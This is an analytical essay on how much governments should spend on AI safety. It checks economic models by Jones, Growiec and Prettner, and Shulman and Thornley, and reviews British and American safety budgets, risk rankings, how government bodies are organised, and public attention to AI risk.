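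Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, such as a risk between 0% and 2% and a value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. The average budget was 8.1% of GDP. The budget was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP.

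Jones supports these large figures with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. If people will pay that much to limit a 0.3% risk, they might pay as much to limit a 1% risk. Jones acknowledges that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount, and that the pandemic was short. People could also see the deaths and knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas voters have no comparable evidence for any AI safety programme.

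### A check on the large numbers

The baseline result is inconsistent with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This cuts each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000, or a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as a single unit, which makes the spending look ten times cheaper than it is. With consistent units, the best baseline budget is zero, because even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The 8.1% average comes from the same formula, so it is also too high.

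This does not show that governments should spend nothing. It shows how much depends on the assumption that a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove only a quarter of a percentage point of risk. That assumption is a guess, and the first few billion dollars could do far better. A finance ministry can avoid the guess by working backwards from the budget:

> break-even cut in risk = budget ÷ (population × value of a statistical life)

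If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, a budget of $100 billion breaks even if it cuts everyone's risk of death by about 0.003 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, that means removing 0.3% of it. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending of this size, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. But on Jones's baseline assumption it would achieve only a third of the required reduction, so early spending would have to be about three times as effective as the baseline to break even.

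Gilson reports Jones's more ambitious minimum of 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Each year's spending would have to cut the risk by about 0.009 points. That may be achievable, but $310 billion is at least 150 times what philanthropists will commit to AI safety in 2026, and the field could not use that much at once. A sensible government would raise its spending in steps and check what each step achieved.

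### The price of removing a risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner reach even larger figures by asking what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, for ever, to be certain of avoiding an AI catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it takes control, and a further 1% chance that it does so 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption. If the immediate risk is 10% and there is no later risk, the planner would give up 87.5% in a typical case.

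These figures are so high partly because, if all goes well, AI makes the economy grow by 5% to 40% a year, so extinction would destroy enormous future wealth. At a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up about 15% of consumption to avoid the two 1% risks if growth is 5%, and 29% if growth is 40%. For someone who expects AI to change the economy slowly, the figure should be nearer the bottom of this range.

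Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on safety. But 10% of consumption is the most the planner would pay to eliminate the risk with certainty, which no existing programme offers. The most common mistake in using this kind of research is to treat that maximum as a recommended budget. Suppose a research programme has a one-in-ten chance of working, and would remove a tenth of the risk if it did. It removes 1% of the risk in expectation, so it is worth roughly 0.1% of consumption a year, or about $19 billion in the United States. This would still be a very large increase in spending, but it is a hundredth of the 10% figure.

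### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley list specific measures that the United States could take against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters over ten years for less than $400 billion in total. They judge that these measures would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

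Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at a deliberately low $7 million, which puts the total benefit at $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7% a year. This reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if only those Americans are counted.

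Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They defend it by imagining many worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They consider 0.5 points more likely, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. Even with the lower figure, they assume more than ten times as much safety per dollar as Jones does in the baseline.

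AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, or 3%, of the package's roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. Most of the money is for vaccines, protective equipment and a network that would search waste water for new pathogens. The package as a whole could therefore pass the test even if the AI part achieved nothing. On the same cautious assumptions, the benefits of the AI part would cover its cost if it cut the risk of such a catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points over the decade.

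Shulman and Thornley also explain why a democracy should not give overwhelming weight to future generations in its policy. Such a government might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in extinction risk, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Most voters would reject this, and the government would soon lose power. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is based on what citizens will pay for their own safety, so it rarely leads to policies that require much more from them. If citizens also want to help later generations, perhaps by paying for refuges, Shulman and Thornley think the government should respect that wish too.

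Cost-benefit analysis has little appeal at election time, and it may persuade officials more than ministers. But governments can use it to decide which measures deserve money, even if politicians defend those measures in other terms. It also gives governments a reason to share costs. A $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than the $646 billion it would gain, but could be worth funding for a group of countries that split the bill.

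### How much risk to accept for faster growth

A government that can block or delay a technology must also weigh its benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. Higher risk aversion means extra income matters less to people who are already well off.

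| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a little more risk than 10% growth does, because there is a ceiling on how much good consumption can do. Halving the death rate justifies far more risk, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. A government's view of AI should therefore depend heavily on whether it expects AI to produce new medicines or only new products.

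Poor people may reasonably accept more risk than rich people, since extra income benefits them more. A single national answer on how much risk to accept hides this disagreement, and one country's decision exposes all the others to the risk.

Growiec and Prettner's planner is far more cautious. With risk aversion of 1.5 and AI-driven growth of 30% a year, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. In their model, a future of ordinary growth is worth more than 99% as much as one of abundance, so the planner has little to gain from taking the risk. Small changes in how economists model the value of money can move the acceptable risk from one in three to less than 1%, so a ministry should distrust any single figure.

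In the models, safety work has an additional value. Suppose a society accepts a risk of up to 4.9%, and the actual risk is 6%. Research that lowers the risk to 4% saves lives in expectation and also lets the society enjoy the technology's benefits, which it would otherwise forgo.

### What governments spend

Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies in the field, tests advanced models and develops ways to reduce their risks. DSIT, the science and technology ministry it belongs to, plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. At 2% inflation, the £60 million would buy about 6% less in the last year of the plan than in the first.

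| British budget, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Four-year total |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £240 million |
| National Measurement System | £558 million |
| Office for Life Sciences | £925 million |
| Research funding aimed directly at AI | £1.6 billion |
| DSIT's whole allocation | £58.5 billion |

The last figure comes from UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, also supplies the £1.6 billion, which is nearly seven times the institute's budget. Some of that money will go to making AI systems easier to explain and supervise, which overlaps with safety work. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute's £240 million is part of a £2 billion plan that is mostly about expanding the use of AI. The total also leaves out safety work elsewhere in government, such as the new AI biosecurity laboratory and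 the National Cyber Security Centre.

British departments value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, much less than American ones do. In a population of 69 million, spending £60 million breaks even if it cuts each person's risk of death by about 1 in 2.3 million. A budget ten times as large would need to cut it by 1 in 230,000. Both reductions look small next to a 1% risk. But companies build most of the leading models abroad, and an institute that cannot block a release has to rely on their cooperation. The Treasury should ask how often the institute's tests have led a developer to change a model, and what another £60 million would add.

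The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million to establish it, then called the AI Safety Institute. That figure covers start-up funding and excludes work by the intelligence agencies and the military. The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only one of its units works on safety. The office also promotes AI and enforces the AI Act. Its power to demand information from companies may be more useful than a larger research budget.

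Governments spend far more on older problems than on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley cite the Biden administration's request for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, though not all of that was necessarily spent. Britain promised £11.6 billion over five years to help poorer countries deal with climate change, an average of about £2.3 billion a year, or nearly 40 times the institute's yearly budget. The gap does not prove that AI safety gets too little, because vaccine factories and power grids are expensive, while testing a model mainly requires skilled people and computing time.

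### What official rankings measure

Many governments keep registers of the dangers they should prepare for. Britain's National Risk Register describes a "reasonable worst case" for each emergency and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The method suits AI less well than floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks, for which officials can imagine a particular event and plan a response. Britain mostly treats AI as a chronic risk, a continuing problem that makes emergencies more likely, and analyses such risks separately. A reader who looks for AI next to pandemics in the main ranking may wrongly conclude that officials consider it unimportant.

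Considering only "reasonable" worst cases also gives rare disasters too little weight. If planners exclude a 1% chance of losing 30 million people as too remote or speculative, the ranking omits an expected loss of 300,000 lives. Planners have good reasons for the limit, since they cannot stockpile for everything, but the resulting list of what to prepare for does not rank risks by expected harm.

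The World Economic Forum asks more than 1,300 experts and leaders how severe various risks would be. In its *Global Risks Report 2026*, "adverse outcomes of AI" came 30th over the next two years but 5th over the next ten. The rise suggests that respondents think AI will become more dangerous. The survey has three weaknesses as a guide to budgets:

- Respondents rate severity, so a ranking does not reveal how likely they think a harm is, or what anyone could do about it.
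- The category covers everything from faulty decisions to catastrophe. Two people who give it the same score may fear different things.
- Misinformation and cyber attacks have entries of their own, although AI contributes to both. Moving them into the AI category, or splitting that category in two, would change its rank without changing any danger.

The Forum also collected the answers in 2025, before AI's results in mathematics and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn. A ministry can use such lists to notice problems it has neglected, but not to set a budget.

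### Who should be in charge

AI affects the work of several ministries, which is a better argument for coordination than for a larger budget. A government can create a dedicated agency, set up a committee of ministers, or put specialists in every ministry.

A central agency brings scarce experts together. If a government could hire 60 people who understand advanced models and spread them evenly over 20 ministries, each ministry would have three, too few to test a new model before its release. A central agency could test the model once for all of them. But its experts may know little about the places where models are used, such as hospitals, and an agency inside one ministry cannot give orders to the others.

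Specialists in a health ministry know which AI mistakes would injure patients, and the ministry already has powers over hospitals. But they may never learn that the transport ministry has found the same fault in the same model. A committee drawn from both ministries can decide how to handle the fault, because its members can commit their ministries to a decision. However, it usually has few staff of its own, and its members depend on others to brief them well.

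Britain is combining two of these arrangements. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The committee can settle disputes between ministries, while the AI Security Institute supplies technical knowledge. Having the prime minister as chair gives the committee's decisions weight, but it also means the committee must compete with other crises for his time. It will do little to prevent incidents if it meets only after they happen.

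In the United States, by contrast, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. An intelligence chief has access to secret information about foreign laboratories and can act on it quickly. But such a body may focus more on rivalry with China than on accidents at home, and outsiders will find it hard to check its secret work. Both bodies are too new to judge by results.

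A government can assign responsibility for each harm according to its cause. A central agency should handle faults in the models themselves, because one correction protects every user. Ministries should handle harms that depend on local conditions, such as a hospital's use of a diagnostic system. The committee should decide matters that neither can settle alone, including who can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. Of the 60 experts, 45 might work at the agency and 15 on loan to the ministries with the most at stake. The government should also name one official who can make the first decision in an emergency, because bodies that share responsibility may each wait for another to act.

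### Attention as a limited resource

Ministers' time is limited, even when the government can borrow more money. For example, a Cabinet committee that met for two hours a month would have 24 hours a year for child safety, jobs, electricity for data centres, military uses and loss of control. An extra hour on one of these would leave an hour less for the others, even if the budget for all of them doubled.

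The largest problem is not always the best use of a minister's time. Officials can review a research programme without ministers, but only ministers can negotiate a treaty or ask parliament for emergency powers. A severe risk may need only two hours of ministers' time a year, if they use it to assign responsibility and approve a plan. It is a common mistake to count speeches and meetings as progress rather than as time and effort spent.

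Public opinion affects how much attention politicians give a problem. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of American adults said that AI's growing role in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned. Worry is widespread, but the survey didn't measure how AI ranks against other problems. Someone can worry about AI and still vote on prices, health care or immigration. Polls in which people choose between problems are better evidence of priority, and polls in which they name a problem unprompted are better still, because reading out a list that includes AI brings it to mind. Wording matters too, because a respondent who says "AI" may mean lost jobs, unsafe chatbots or extinction, and a safety agency can do little about lost jobs.

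*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested the charge that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms such as discrimination and false information. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about their concerns.

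Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe increased their concern about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. This result is more convincing because concern about immediate harms started high and had plenty of room to fall.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that readers have a fixed capacity for worry, but weaker evidence about politics. Participants read a few headlines rather than following a story for months, and answering a survey didn't require them to give anything up. Newspapers have limited front pages and parliaments have limited sitting days, so a debate on extinction could still displace one on discrimination even if voters care about both. To test this, researchers would need to track what legislatures debate and fund as coverage of each danger rises and falls.
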